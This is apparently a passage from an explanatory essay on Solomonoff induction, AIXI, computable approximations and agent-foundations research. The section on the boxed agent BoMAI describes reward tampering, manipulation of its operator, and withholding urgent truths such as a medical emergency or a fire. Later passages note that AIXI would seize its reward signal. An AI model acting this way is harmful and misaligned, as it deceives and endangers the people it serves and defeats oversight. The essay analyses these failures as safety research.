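Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, keep the reward but try to make the outside world irrelevant to it. Their agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards between 0 and 1. BoMAI maximizes only the reward of the current episode, which ends before the door opens. If the operator leaves early, all remaining rewards in the episode are 0.

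Suppose the owner is the operator and asks for a watering plan. Unlike the robot on her home network, BoMAI can't gain anything by taking over a server, because its rewards for the episode are settled before its actions can affect the outside world.

BoMAI also avoids exploring on its own. A human mentor chooses all the actions in some episodes, with a probability that depends on how much BoMAI expects to learn from the mentor's actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that this probability goes to zero and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. The proof assumes that BoMAI's candidate programs include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, which is why BoMAI requires far too much computation to run.

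The room makes outside influence useless to BoMAI, but BoMAI also has to believe this. The computer stores the operator's rewards in its memory. One model of the world might define the reward as the number the operator typed, and another as the number the memory finally contains. As with the hijacked server, only tampering would reveal which model is right. Under the second model, BoMAI could gain by tricking the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changes the stored numbers.

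Cohen and colleagues therefore use a prior that penalizes programs for the storage they need, which favors models in which the outside world stands still while the door is closed. They prove that BoMAI eventually believes that nothing it does to the outside world can affect its reward. The proof requires a further assumption about how much storage different models need, which they support with experiments.

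The prior took several attempts to design. *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, the post that introduced the agent, offered prizes for criticism. The largest prize, $120, went to Wei Dai for pointing out that simulated aliens who predict accurately may have a short description. The 2020 version replaced the prior and no longer needed two of the earlier assumptions.

The proof also covers only the long run. The post's author suspects that the agent is unambitious from the start but hasn't proved it. A commenter argues that long-run safety is easier to get than it seems, because a bad model loses weight whenever it predicts wrongly and so can cause trouble only a finite number of times. But any one of those times could do permanent damage.

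A BoMAI with no interest in the outside world still has a reason to influence the operator. *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* concedes that it would manipulate her mind to get the maximum reward if it could. A commenter gives the example of an operator who describes her symptoms and asks whether she needs emergency treatment. If she does, BoMAI has a reason to say no, because she would otherwise leave and the rewards would stop. It would have the same reason to deny that the greenhouse was on fire.

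Christiano objects more generally that such a system gives answers that look good to a person but may not be good. The author suggests a variant in which the operator uses each answer to make a prediction, and the reward depends on how that prediction turns out. Without this check, the owner has to rate a watering plan before it is tried, so BoMAI learns to write plans that convince her in the room, whether or not they would help the tomatoes.

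## Computation: from the definition to programs that run

No program can compute M exactly, however long it runs. A faster computer therefore wouldn't make exact Solomonoff induction possible, though it would help with an exhaustive search in chess, which is only slow. Approximations have to replace the definition with one that a program can satisfy, as well as save time, and each replacement gives up different guarantees.

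### Why M can only be approached from below

We can approximate M(x) by running all programs in turn, a few steps at a time, and adding 2^(−l(p)) once the output of a program p is found to begin with x. The total never falls, and it converges to M(x), but we never know how close it is, because a 40-bit program that has printed nothing for a century may still print x and add 2⁻⁴⁰.

A better method can't fix this, because a program that computed M(x) to any desired accuracy would solve the halting problem.

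1. Take any program h and build a program q that runs h and prints x if h stops. Suppose q has 40 bits.
2. Compute M(x) accurately enough, and run the list until its total is less than 2⁻⁴⁰ below M(x).
3. If q has not printed x by then, it never will, because its weight would lift the total above M(x).
4. So h never stops. The same steps work for every h, and Turing proved that no general procedure can do this.

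Predictions are harder to approximate than M itself because they are ratios. Suppose the totals so far are ¼ for x and ⅛ for x1, so the estimated probability that the next bit is 1 is ½. Then a slow program prints x0 and adds ⅛ to the total for x, so the estimate falls to ⅓. Another prints x1 and adds 1/16 to both totals, so the estimate rises to 3/7. The estimates converge, but they can move in either direction before they do. This makes the prediction limit-computable, which means that some program produces guesses that converge to it, without indicating when they are close.

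### Degrees of incomputability

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) sorts these definitions by the kind of question a hypercomputer would have to answer to compute them. Whether a program ever stops is a first-level question. If the program does stop, running it will eventually show that. Whether a program goes on printing forever is a second-level question. The answer is yes if, after every bit, another bit appears at some later step, and no finite run can confirm either a yes or a no. A hypercomputer that answers all first-level questions can compute everything that is limit-computable.

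| Quantity | How difficult it is |
|---|---|
| M(x) | A program can approach it from below |
| M's probability for the next bit | Limit-computable, but no program can always approach it from one side |
| The same, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one | Limit-computable |
| M without the programs that stop printing | Not limit-computable on some universal machines |
| A policy within a small margin ε of AIXI's | Limit-computable, but not computable on some universal machines |
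| Exact AIXI | Not computable on any universal machine; answers to second-level questions are enough |

The fourth row matters for an agent that might die. A designer who wants to eliminate the missing probability in M can rescale M without making it less computable. Deleting the programs that cause the missing probability is much harder, because the designer has to know which programs will print forever.

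*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a short proof that no program can implement AIXI exactly. If one did, another program could contain a copy of it and serve as its environment, giving reward 0 as long as the agent does what the copy does and reward 1 forever after the first deviation. AIXI would always match its copy and receive 0. Because it learns to predict its own rewards correctly, the reward it expects would sink toward zero. But this environment has some positive weight w in the prior, and deviating earns the full reward there, so the reward AIXI expects can't fall below w, which is a contradiction.

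Choosing an action is also harder than estimating its value, because of ties. If opening the left valve is worth 0.60 and opening the right one 0.59, good enough estimates will eventually show which is better. If both are worth exactly 0.60, the order of the estimates may keep changing forever, and a rule such as "in a tie, open the left" doesn't help, because the program can never establish that there is a tie. An agent can avoid this problem by accepting any action whose value is within, say, 0.01 of the best. It can then keep its current choice until another looks clearly better, and since the estimates converge, it will switch only finitely often.

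This result depends on how a policy's value is defined. Hutter's original definition for an endless lifetime effectively counts only rewards in histories that never end. Suppose one action earns a reward of 1 and then the environment stops, while another earns 0.01 and the environment continues without further rewards. The agent takes the 0.01. With discounted rewards and some universal machines, Leike and Hutter show that even an agent within a small margin of this version of AIXI isn't limit-computable. They recommend a recursive definition that counts every reward the agent receives. If rewards are never negative, each further hour can only add to the total, so a program can approach it from below.

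In the 2017 paper, Leike and Hutter state that exact AIXI is not limit-computable on the recursive definition either, but the bounds they list for it are too weak to establish this. They show that answers to second-level questions are enough to compute exact AIXI and that, on some universal machine, it is at least as hard as the halting problem. The stronger lower bound applies to optimal policies in certain other environments.

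Most of this difficulty comes from the universal prior, because a program can find a policy within any chosen margin of the best if the agent knows its environment and that environment's probabilities are computable. Exploration need not add to the difficulty, since *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) constructs a limit-computable variant of BayesExp that is still optimal in the weak sense.

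Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal for a perfect agent has to be limit-computable, since it would otherwise be useless as a guide to practice. That is a reasonable minimum but a low one, because limit computability puts no bound on how long a program takes to settle on the right answer. The robot has to set its valves every hour, and a program whose guesses converge to the right action could still give settings that would flood the greenhouse every hour this year.

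### AIXItl: the best program with a proof

Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 and also proposed a computable agent with its own guarantee. His first idea was to include in AIXI's mixture only programs of up to l bits that run for at most t steps. This agent would still have to consider every possible percept, and a single camera image can have 2 to the power of 66 million possible values. Its guarantee would also compare it only with programs that plan by the same exhaustive search, and Hutter points out that such programs play chess very badly.

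AIXItl instead searches through complete policies. Each candidate is a program that outputs an action and an estimate of its future reward in every cycle. AIXItl takes the action of the candidate with the highest estimate. A poor program could be selected because its estimate is too high, so AIXItl admits only programs with a proof that they never overestimate their expected reward under AIXI's prior.

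1. Write down every string of up to a fixed length and check whether it is a valid proof that some program never overrates itself. Keep the programs for which it is.
2. Discard those longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run all remaining programs on the history so far. If one takes more than t steps, stop it and set its claim to 0.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest claim, receive the next percept, and return to the third step.

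Hutter proves that AIXItl's value estimate is always at least as high as that of any program within these limits that has such a proof. An estimate that never exceeds its program's true value can still get arbitrarily close to the best possible value, because that value can be approximated from below. Hutter therefore expects AIXItl to behave like AIXI in some sense as all the limits grow.

One decision takes on the order of 2ˡ × t steps, or about 1.3 × 10³⁶ steps with l = 100 and t = one million. A computer that does 10¹⁸ steps a second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers of the early 2020s, would need some 40 billion years, about three times the age of the universe. This gives the robot the best of the programs that fit into 12.5 bytes. Each additional bit of program length doubles the time. Checking the proofs happens only once but takes far more steps, because a proof about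 a program is normally much longer than the program. With proofs of up to 1,000 bits, it takes about 10³⁰⁷ steps.

The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because AIXItl ranks programs by how much reward they can be proved to earn. Suppose one program would earn 1,500 by harvest, but no short proof shows that it earns more than 0. Another keeps both valves shut and would earn 200, and a short proof shows that it earns at least 150. AIXItl follows the second. Hutter acknowledges this limitation and adds that a program may be unable to continue a plan that another began, much as a chess player struggles to take over someone else's game.

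### Levin search and the speed prior

In 1973, Leonid Levin had described a more efficient way to search through programs. It applies to problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. In phase i, Levin search runs every program p of up to i bits for 2^(i − l(p)) steps and checks whatever the program prints. Suppose a 20-bit program finds the factors in 1,024 steps. It gets that many steps in phase 30, and by the end of that phase the search has taken at most about two billion steps. If the shortest such program had 40 bits, the search could take a million times longer.

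A program succeeds in the phase whose number is its length plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time. If we use this sum instead of length alone to set prior probabilities, doubling a program's running time lowers its probability as much as adding a bit to its code. Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced a prior of this type, the speed prior, in 2002. Unlike M, it is computable, because a program that has run for a very long time can contribute only a tiny amount, which limits how much remains uncounted.

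A computable prior can still be impractical. In 2016, Filan, Leike and Hutter proved that one such prior predicts well when a polynomial-time program can estimate the true probabilities. However, their method of computing it takes doubly exponential time, so ten bits of data could take 2¹⁰²⁴ steps. They also proved that no method can compute it in polynomial time.

A deeper objection is that the true hypothesis may require a long computation. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Blaine gives the example of a quantum computer with a million qubits. As far as anyone knows, an ordinary computer would need about 2 to the power of one million steps to simulate it. The logarithmic penalty on running time is then a million bits, the same as if the laws of physics contained a million bits of arbitrary detail. Blaine concludes that the speed prior gives quantum mechanics a probability of zero, which Ashley corrects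 to nearly zero.

Blaine also thinks the penalty lacks a justification. Each extra bit of code picks one of two alternatives, so the probability has to be divided between them, whereas extra running time doesn't pick between alternatives. Assuming that quantum states collapse wouldn't rescue the speed prior, because a large quantum computer can do an enormous amount of computation before any collapse.

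The objection is strong if the speed prior is meant to express what we should believe about physics, but weaker if the aim is to predict the robot's readings. A million bits is about one sixty-sixth of one camera image, so if a simulation of the quantum computer predicted the images better than any fast program, the evidence could overcome the penalty fairly quickly. The greenhouse probably contains no such evidence, in which case the robot loses little by using the fast program.

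AIXItl avoids this objection because its time limit applies only to the candidate policies. Their claims must still be justified against AIXI's full prior, which includes worlds that take any amount of time to compute. A short proof can sometimes establish what a slow program would print without the program being run.

### Beliefs before the computation is finished

AIXItl ignores any claim it has no proof of, even a probable one. A person who has not computed the billionth decimal digit of π can still offer nine to one against its being a 7. Ordinary probability theory does not allow such odds, because it gives every mathematical truth a probability of one. In 2015, Soares pointed out that a theory of beliefs about unfinished computations was missing. Scott Garrabrant, Soares and three colleagues published one in 2016, which they called logical induction.

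Logical induction works like a market. Each sentence in a formal language, such as "this program prints 1 on its thousandth run", has a share that pays 1 if the sentence is true. The share's price is the reasoner's probability for that sentence. Each day, a theorem prover publishes more proofs. Traders are programs that use the prices to compute, in polynomial time, what to buy or sell. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no such trader can exploit.

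Garrabrant and colleagues showed that a program can produce such prices. Each day, it combines the trades of a growing list of traders, limits how much each can lose, and searches for prices at which the combined trader has almost nothing to gain. If the digits of π look random to every fast program, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles near 0.1 for digits far beyond those anyone has computed. If the prices stayed at 0.2, a trader that kept selling would make unlimited profits. The same argument applies to every pattern that a fast trader can recognize.

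Logical induction can also learn from sense data if the prover outputs each bit of the robot's readings as a new fact. The probabilities it reaches in the limit then dominate M, meaning they give every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that M gives it. These limits are not computable, but a program can compute the prices on any given day.

Logical induction fills a gap as a theory of belief for a machine that is still calculating, but it doesn't tell the machine what to do. A logical inductor has no actions and no goal, so someone has to add a rule that turns prices into choices. A natural rule is to compare the expected reward given each action. But a bet on what happens if the robot opens both valves pays out only if the robot opens them. If it never does, no trader can profit from correcting a wrong price, so the robot may remain mistaken about an action because it avoids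 that action. Two-valve AIXI has a similar problem.

The guarantees also set no useful deadline for accurate prices. They limit how much a trader can gain over the whole future, so the price of any single sentence may be badly wrong on the day the robot needs it. The published algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

### Approximations that people have built

The best-known program modelled on AIXI is MC-AIXI-CTW, which Joel Veness and colleagues published in 2011. It keeps AIXI's structure but replaces the two parts that need the most computation. It uses a mixture over small decision trees instead of all programs, and it samples possible futures at random instead of searching them exhaustively.

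Each tree uses the most recent bits of the history to assign a probability to the next bit. Suppose the robot records only whether the soil is dry (1) or moist (0), and the readings alternate for eight hours. One tree counts the 0s and 1s without regard to the previous reading. Another keeps separate counts for hours that follow a dry reading and hours that follow a moist one. After counting *a* zeros and *b* ones, a tree assigns a probability of (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1) to the next bit being 1, using the counts that apply to that hour. The first tree gives the eight readings a probability of about 0.0011, and the second about 0.075. If both started with a weight of ½, the second now has 98.6 percent of the weight.

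There are 26 such trees of depth up to three and 458,330 of depth up to five. The context-tree weighting method (the CTW in the name) averages over all of them without listing them. It stores the counts in one large tree, and each branching point averages its own prediction with the combined prediction of the branches below it. Each new bit changes only the points along one path, which has six points at depth five. Trees with fewer branches get more weight, as shorter programs do in Solomonoff induction. As in AIXI, actions are inputs and don't count as evidence.

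To plan, the agent simulates many possible futures. It draws percepts at random from the mixture and favours actions that have done well in earlier simulations or that it has rarely tried. Veness and colleagues tested it on games including noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker and a version of Pac-Man, without giving it the rules. In Pac-Man it had to cross a 17-by-17 maze with four ghosts, and it received only 16 bits of observation per move. It learned to avoid walls and ghosts, but not to hunt the ghosts after eating a power pill.

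For the greenhouse, the design would work only with much simpler data. If the action, moisture reading and reward took 13 bits an hour, a tree of depth 39 would cover the last three hours. Detecting that the owner waters by hand every seventh day would require a tree that covers 168 hours, or about 2,200 bits. One camera image would require a depth of 66 million. Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng addressed this problem in 2022 by replacing raw bits with features described in logic, and used the resulting agent to control simulated epidemics on large contact networks.

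In 2024, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate Solomonoff induction directly. They generated training data by feeding random bits to a universal machine, stopped each program after a limited number of steps, and trained the networks to predict the next symbol in sequences of 256 symbols. The time-limited version of M has the lowest average log loss of any predictor on such data, so a network that was large enough and reached that minimum would match it.

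Training isn't guaranteed to reach that minimum, so how close networks get has to be measured. Larger networks generally did better, and training on program output also improved predictions on some other kinds of sequences. No one can compute the exact target for the program data, so it is hard to know how far off the networks were. For sequences generated by small trees, however, context-tree weighting gives the exact Bayesian answer, so networks trained on those sequences can be checked against it.

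Peter Bloem extended the approach in 2025 by training networks first on the output of random computations and then on real data. They learned faster and generalized better than networks trained only on real data. This suggests that random programs contain some structure that real data share, but it doesn't show that the networks' probabilities for the real data resemble M's.

### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

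In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025), Jun Wan and Lingrui Mei make a much broader claim. They argue that training a language model approximates the Solomonoff prior, because lowering the loss amounts to shortening a program, and that predicting the next token approximates Solomonoff induction. Language models do resemble M in that both predict how a sequence continues, and log loss is a natural score for both.

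The firmest part of the argument is that any computable predictor can be used to encode a text in about as many bits as the predictor's total log loss on it. The code doesn't have to include the finished network, because someone who has the training program can decode the text by repeating the training run step by step. The text's Kolmogorov complexity is therefore at most the length of the training program plus the total log loss during training, give or take a few bits, so lower losses give a tighter limit.

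This shows that M does at least as well as the language model, up to a constant. It does not show whether the model does nearly as well as M, which is what "approximates" would normally mean. Putnam's argument shows that no computable predictor can do so on every sequence. A precise version of the claim would have to specify which texts the two agree on and how closely.

Describing training as a search for short programs is partly an analogy. Training usually adjusts a fixed number of parameters, so as the loss falls, the encoding of the text gets shorter but the network's code doesn't. M also averages over all programs, while an ordinary training run ends with one set of parameters. That set may behave like an average over many rules, but nobody has shown that it weights those rules by program length.

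Several experiments are consistent with the idea but don't test it directly. Wan and Mei used their theory to choose examples for a model's prompt, preferring those on which the model was less confident, and this improved text classification. But many other theories of learning would also recommend difficult examples. Goldblum and colleagues found in 2023 that language models prefer to generate sequences of low complexity, even before training. Solomonoff's prior also favors simplicity, but this finding doesn't establish that each extra bit of program length halves the probability.

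In 2023, Delétang and colleagues measured how well language models compress data. Chinchilla reduced image patches to 43.4 percent of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4 percent, although it was trained mainly on text. The standard image format PNG reduced the same images to 58.5 percent, and the audio format FLAC reduced the speech to 30.3 percent. These figures exclude the model's own size. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, while each dataset was only one gigabyte. Solomonoff's prior halves a program's weight for every extra bit of length, so by that standard the model is a poor explanation of one gigabyte of data, though it could still be a good explanation of its much larger training data.

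The evidence supports a modest version of the claim. Large language models are strong general-purpose compressors with some preference for simple patterns. No computable compressor can beat M by more than a constant, but the error bound for M doesn't carry over to language models.

### From a sum over programs to an integral over parameters

A result from September 2026 makes one connection between programs and models with continuous parameters precise. M is a sum over separate programs. A statistical model, such as a neural network, usually has parameters that can take any value in some range, so a Bayesian has to integrate over them:

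Zₙ = ∫ φ(w) · p(z₁ | w) · … · p(zₙ | w) dw

Here w stands for the parameters, φ is their prior density, and Zₙ is the evidence, the probability the whole model assigns to n observations. In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, Troiani and Murfet (2026) show that the sum for M contains approximations to such integrals. They build one program that generates data from the model and improves its approximation as it runs.

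The example has two parameters, w₁ and w₂, each between 0 and 1, and the probability of drawing a 1 is (4 + w₁ + w₂)/16. The program starts at the centre of the square of possible parameters, where this probability is 5/16, and draws the first bit. It then uses random bits to pick one of the square's four quarters, moves to the centre of that quarter, and draws the second bit. Before drawing the third bit, it picks a quarter of the current square twice more, which leaves one of 64 small squares. It uses the same small square for the fourth bit.

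The program divides just fast enough that its error in the logarithm of the probability is at most 1/t² for observation t. These errors add up to at most π²/6, however many observations there are. The probability that the program gives to the data therefore always stays within a factor of about 5.2 of Zₙ. Since this is a single program of fixed length, dominance gives

−log M(z₁…zₙ) ≤ −log Zₙ + constant

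The constant depends on the description of the model but not on the data. The main technical step is constructing one program that works for every n, because with a separate program for each n, the constant might grow with the data.

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how Zₙ behaves when different parameters can produce the same predictions, as often happens in neural networks. If the observations are independent draws from one distribution and some further conditions hold, then

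−log Zₙ = nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded random term

The first term is the loss of the best parameters w₀. The learning coefficient λ measures the extra loss from having to find them, and the whole number m sets a smaller correction. In a regular model, λ is half the number of parameters. In the example, only the sum w₁ + w₂ affects the predictions, so λ is ½ instead of 1 if the true sum lies strictly between 0 and 2. After a million observations, λ log n is about 10 bits, half the amount for two separate parameters.

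Combining the two formulas gives an upper bound on M's log loss that depends on both kinds of simplicity. The length of the model's description adds a constant to the bound, and the learning coefficient determines how fast the rest grows. This helps explain how a model with very many parameters can still count as simple.

Like the compression argument for language models, the theorem bounds M's loss only from above, using the loss of a practical model, so M may do far better than that model. The theorem also requires every parameter setting to give every outcome at least a fixed positive probability, which excludes models that make definite predictions. The part with the learning coefficient doesn't apply to the robot's hourly readings, because wet soil at noon makes wet soil at one o'clock more likely. The theorem concerns Bayesian averaging over all parameters, not the single set that ordinary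 training finds.

### What an approximation can still promise

Dominance over the remaining hypotheses is the guarantee that survives best. If a program averages exactly over a smaller set of hypotheses, its total log loss can exceed that of any member by at most the logarithm of one over that member's weight. The one-line proof for the universal mixture also works for any weighted list of hypotheses.

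Context-tree weighting shows how well this can work. On a million bits of data, its total log loss exceeds that of the best tree with 16 end points, each with its own fixed probability, by at most about 175 bits. About 31 of these bits come from not knowing the tree's shape in advance, and the other 144 come from having to learn the 16 probabilities. The bound holds for every sequence, but if no small tree predicts the data well, the method may also predict poorly.

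By Putnam's argument, no approximation is guaranteed to learn every computable pattern. Neth pointed out that approximations also lose the guarantee that two choices of universal machine will eventually lead to the same predictions. A trained network isn't even guaranteed dominance unless someone proves that it carries out the average. Its results on test data are evidence only about similar data, so the owner would have to test it again in a new greenhouse.

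Guarantees for action are even weaker. With enough simulations, MC-AIXI-CTW's search finds the best action according to its model, but AIXI's problems with exploration remain, and planning magnifies errors in the model. Suppose the model's forecast for the greenhouse has only a one in a thousand chance of being wrong in any given hour. If these errors are independent, the probability of at least one in the 2,160 hours until harvest is about 88 percent. A watering error may matter little if the robot notices it and replans an hour later, but if a hose bursts, it may be too late by then to correct the plan.

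## What a specification that cannot be run is good for

No computer can run Solomonoff induction or AIXI, and the programs that can run have few of their guarantees. An engineer might reasonably ask what use the definitions are. People who defend them usually start with the example of chess.

### Poe and Shannon

In an 1836 essay, Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, had to be a hoax with a person hidden inside. He was right about the person, but his reason was that no machine could play chess. He argued that the gears of something like Charles Babbage's calculating machine can do algebra because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas in chess neither a player's move nor the opponent's reply is determined by what came before. As Ashley remarks in Yudkowsky's dialogue, Poe had identified the hard part of computer chess, which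 is the branching of moves and replies. He only missed that a machine with fixed gears can work through the branches one after another.

In 1950, the mathematician Claude Shannon published the first paper on computer chess. It included a procedure for perfect play, which can be stated by working backwards from finished games. A position is winning if at least one move leads to a position that is losing for the opponent. It is losing if every move leads to a position that is winning for the opponent, and otherwise it is a draw. The tree of possible games is finite because a game ends in a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The tree has about 10¹²⁰ branches, so a computer that examined 10¹⁸ of them per second would need 10¹⁰² seconds. Shannon also described a faster method, which searches only a few moves ahead and judges the resulting positions by features such as the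 number of pieces left.

Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 47 years after Shannon's paper. Closing the gap took both faster hardware and new ideas such as alpha-beta pruning, which stops examining replies to a move once one reply shows that the move is worse than another the program has already found.

Yudkowsky argues that Poe and Shannon were both far from a champion program, but Shannon knew what the program had to work out and lacked an efficient way to do it, while Poe didn't know what there was to work out. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) applies this to safety. Trees and backtracking (returning from the end of one line of play to try the next) don't make a practical program, but without them it would be hard to justify trusting any shortcut. Counting pieces, for example, is a good shortcut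 to the extent that it agrees with the full search. Someone who has no concept of the full search can only report that counting pieces has worked so far.

### Could you write the code?

We can test whether a proposed definition is an effective specification by trying to write the code for it, assuming a computer with unlimited power. Suppose a philosopher claims that the ideal chess program picks the move with the greatest ideal goodness, and writes G(m) for the goodness of move m. A programmer can write the code that displays the board and reads the opponent's moves, using random numbers as a placeholder for G. But she can't write G itself, even for an unlimited computer, because nothing in the philosopher's paper determines it.

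A faster computer would not help her, and the work on the display only delayed her discovery of the gap. With some practice, she could have found it at a whiteboard by trying to write G in a few lines of pseudocode. This test doesn't require running anything, so it also works for definitions that nobody can run.

An undefined term is harder to notice in a formula that is otherwise precise. For the robot whose computer can get wet, someone might define the value of an action a as

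V(a) = (expected reward, as AIXI calculates it) + R(a)

where R(a) is the expected utility of everything the action does to the robot's own computer. The first term has an exact definition. But the burst hose, the faster processor and the second copy of the program are all inside R, and nobody knows how to write code for R. The formula gives the problem a letter and leaves it unsolved.

One can also pass the test by assuming the difficulty away. Suppose the robot has to decide whether to install a new version of itself. With unlimited computing power, it could simulate the new version exactly and check the results. This is valid code, but it requires the robot to be larger than its successor, and people usually want a more capable successor. The remedy is to add the missing requirement that the robot be able to approve a successor without predicting each of its actions. An agent with unlimited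 time to search for proofs meets this requirement but has new problems, including the endless postponement of the watering described earlier. In both cases, the ease of writing the paper is a warning sign.

### Theorems, exact failures and a standard

An exact definition lets people prove things about an agent that nobody has built. Hutter conjectured that AIXI would become optimal in a weak sense, and Orseau refuted the conjecture. They could not have done this with "an agent that learns everything and then acts well", because that description is too vague to prove or disprove. Likewise, Wyeth and Hutter could test the common assumption about joint AIXI in 2025 only because they first defined that agent exactly.

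A formal specification also lets us state exactly how an agent would go wrong. AIXI's formula includes rewards but no term for its owner's wishes, which is why it would seize the reward signal. Before AIXI, people could argue indefinitely about whether a sufficiently intelligent machine would understand what its makers wanted and do it.

Soares (2016) gives a less familiar example in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. Number all the sentences of arithmetic and let bit n be 1 if sentence n is true. We might want to condition a Solomonoff predictor on the standard axioms and then find the probability of an unproved conjecture. This fails because the predictor gives a total probability of zero to all the complete, consistent lists of sentences that contain those axioms, and Bayes' rule can't condition on an event with zero probability. The failure gave researchers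 the definite task of finding beliefs about mathematics without this defect, and that work produced logical induction.

The third use is as a standard of comparison. Soares and Fallenstein describe Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence as the kind of formula they are looking for, and they use what it lacks to turn a general worry into narrower questions. A better measure would have to score what happens in the environment instead of the agent's observations. To do that, it would need a way to find things like money or flourishing humans in a Turing machine's history.

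The definition is less useful as a standard for practical programs because, as Sterkenburg argued, the universal prior alone can't rank two learning methods.

### What would remain if the task were easier

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, used the test to choose research problems. It asked what we would still be unable to solve even if the challenge were far simpler (Soares 2015, *MIRI's Approach*).

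In his example, a computer the size of Jupiter has access to the internet, robotic factories and laboratories, and must fill the universe with as much diamond (carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms) as possible. We don't mind how it does this or what it takes apart. Even without the usual difficulties of computing power and human values, nobody knows what program to write.

He contrasts this with a task we could solve by brute force. An indestructible box shows a picture, asks questions about it and scores the answers. A version of AIXI limited to programs of a certain length would learn to answer well. The same method works for a box that presents conversations. In this sense, computer vision and language were solved in principle long before they were solved in practice. The box has to be indestructible because the program would otherwise have AIXI's usual incentive to tamper with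 its score.

Diamonds are different because the box doesn't output a score. The program has to find the carbon atoms within each hypothesis, which is the wet-soil problem again. Soares suspected that a brute-force solution would be easier to scale down to real computers than Solomonoff induction, because it would have to describe the world at several levels of detail, as people do.

MIRI then kept only problems that mathematicians could make progress on now, that ordinary AI research would probably not solve, and that nobody could safely leave to a machine. Soares acknowledged that the controversial part is the underlying claim that solving such problems will help, whatever future AI systems look like. In support, he noted that Turing and Alonzo Church worked out a theory of computation before there were electronic computers, and that Andrey Kolmogorov gave probability theory a foundation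 that AI researchers later relied on. These are impressive cases, but he chose them because they succeeded, so they don't show how often people have tried to lay the foundations of a field in advance and produced nothing that anyone used.

### Slow is not the same as uncomputable

The comparison with chess is too favorable to Solomonoff induction. Shannon's full search is a finite calculation, and his simpler method could run on a machine built from Babbage's gears. Looking only a move or two ahead, that machine would play badly, but it would beat some beginners, which is enough to refute Poe. Someone who doubts that a machine can form beliefs about the world can object that no possible computer, however large, could run Solomonoff's rule. Poe could not have made that objection to Shannon's methods. A version of the rule that considers only programs up to some length is finite, but any limit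 high enough to be useful would require more computing power than the observable universe could supply.

There are several stages between having no idea how to solve a problem and having a working program. The first is a solution that needs infinite computing power. Later solutions need a finite but absurd amount, then a computer made of all the matter in the universe, then a few thousand times the computing power we have, and finally only real hardware. Solomonoff reached the first stage, and Shannon came close to the last within a single paper, at least for mediocre chess.

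Defenders can concede most of this and still point out that the stages connect, because a series of finite calculations converges to Solomonoff's predictions. This is enough to answer a skeptic who thinks that "find good hypotheses in raw data" isn't a definite task. Soares takes a similar view in his 2016 comments. When a reviewer complained that an algorithm for beliefs about mathematics takes exponential time, he answered that the earlier ideals were uncomputable, so even a doubly exponential method is progress.

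The reply shows that the definition still helps clarify the task. It doesn't give us reason to expect something like Deep Blue in 47 years, because the later stages may be no easier than the first.

### Whether the limits are the point

Another criticism is that intelligence consists largely of coping with limited computing power, so a theory that assumes unlimited power leaves out most of intelligence. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that an ideal Bayesian simulates every possible universe, which isn't thinking in any ordinary sense, so we shouldn't expect to learn much about thinking from it, even if both give the same answers in the limit. Similarly, the program in the opening example that sorts a list by trying every order defines what a sorted list is but doesn't help us discover merge sort.

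One commenter on *MIRI's Approach* argued that unlimited computing power can make a problem harder, because we are then tempted to predict the distant future in full detail and define a utility function over all those possibilities. Children instead start with a small model of the world and extend the model and their values together. Another commenter argued that the worry about carbon atoms vanishing from an agent's model depends on the agent having a single best model, which only an agent like AIXI has the computing power to use. A real system would switch between rough and detailed models as needed and would build the detailed ones to serve goals it already had. It would still have to connect "diamond" in one model with the right pattern of particles in another, but anyone who built a general AI would have to solve that problem to make it work.

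Soares replied that a program can always leave spare computing power unused, so having more can't make a task harder. The first commenter answered that he had meant the difficulty of finding the right algorithm, and a second participant agreed that the assumption might lead researchers to look in the wrong place.

Soares also gave an example of theory replacing complicated heuristics. The expert systems of the 1970s reasoned from databases of sentences using many improvised rules, and their builders could have concluded that the world is too messy for anything better. Then Judea Pearl and others developed graphical models, which represent how facts depend on one another and connect such reasoning to probability theory. These models replaced a whole class of improvised methods. The commenter disputed this history. He said graphical models took over only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis,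 while expert systems remained dominant in robotics, vision and speech for decades until neural networks displaced them. The networks are more complex than the rules they replaced, but training produces that complexity, and the code people write is simpler.

Developments since 2015 support the commenter's view of how to build capable systems, but they don't settle whether the definition correctly states what an ideal predictor would compute. The shortcuts would make almost no difference to the answers on an imaginary computer large enough to run every program that could describe our universe, though designing them is nearly all the work of building a capable system on a physically possible computer.

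### Momentum or fitness

Ngo also questioned whether intelligence has a simple exact theory. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, he introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018, and the topic comes up in discussions of the value of MIRI's theoretical research. He compared momentum, which has a precise equation, with evolutionary fitness. Fitness is as important to biology as momentum is to physics, but no biologist can calculate it from a few basic traits, because it depends on the entire organism and its surroundings. A realist about rationality expects intelligence to resemble momentum, but Ngo thought it more likely to resemble fitness, since the intelligence we know of, in people, animals and neural networks, is messy.

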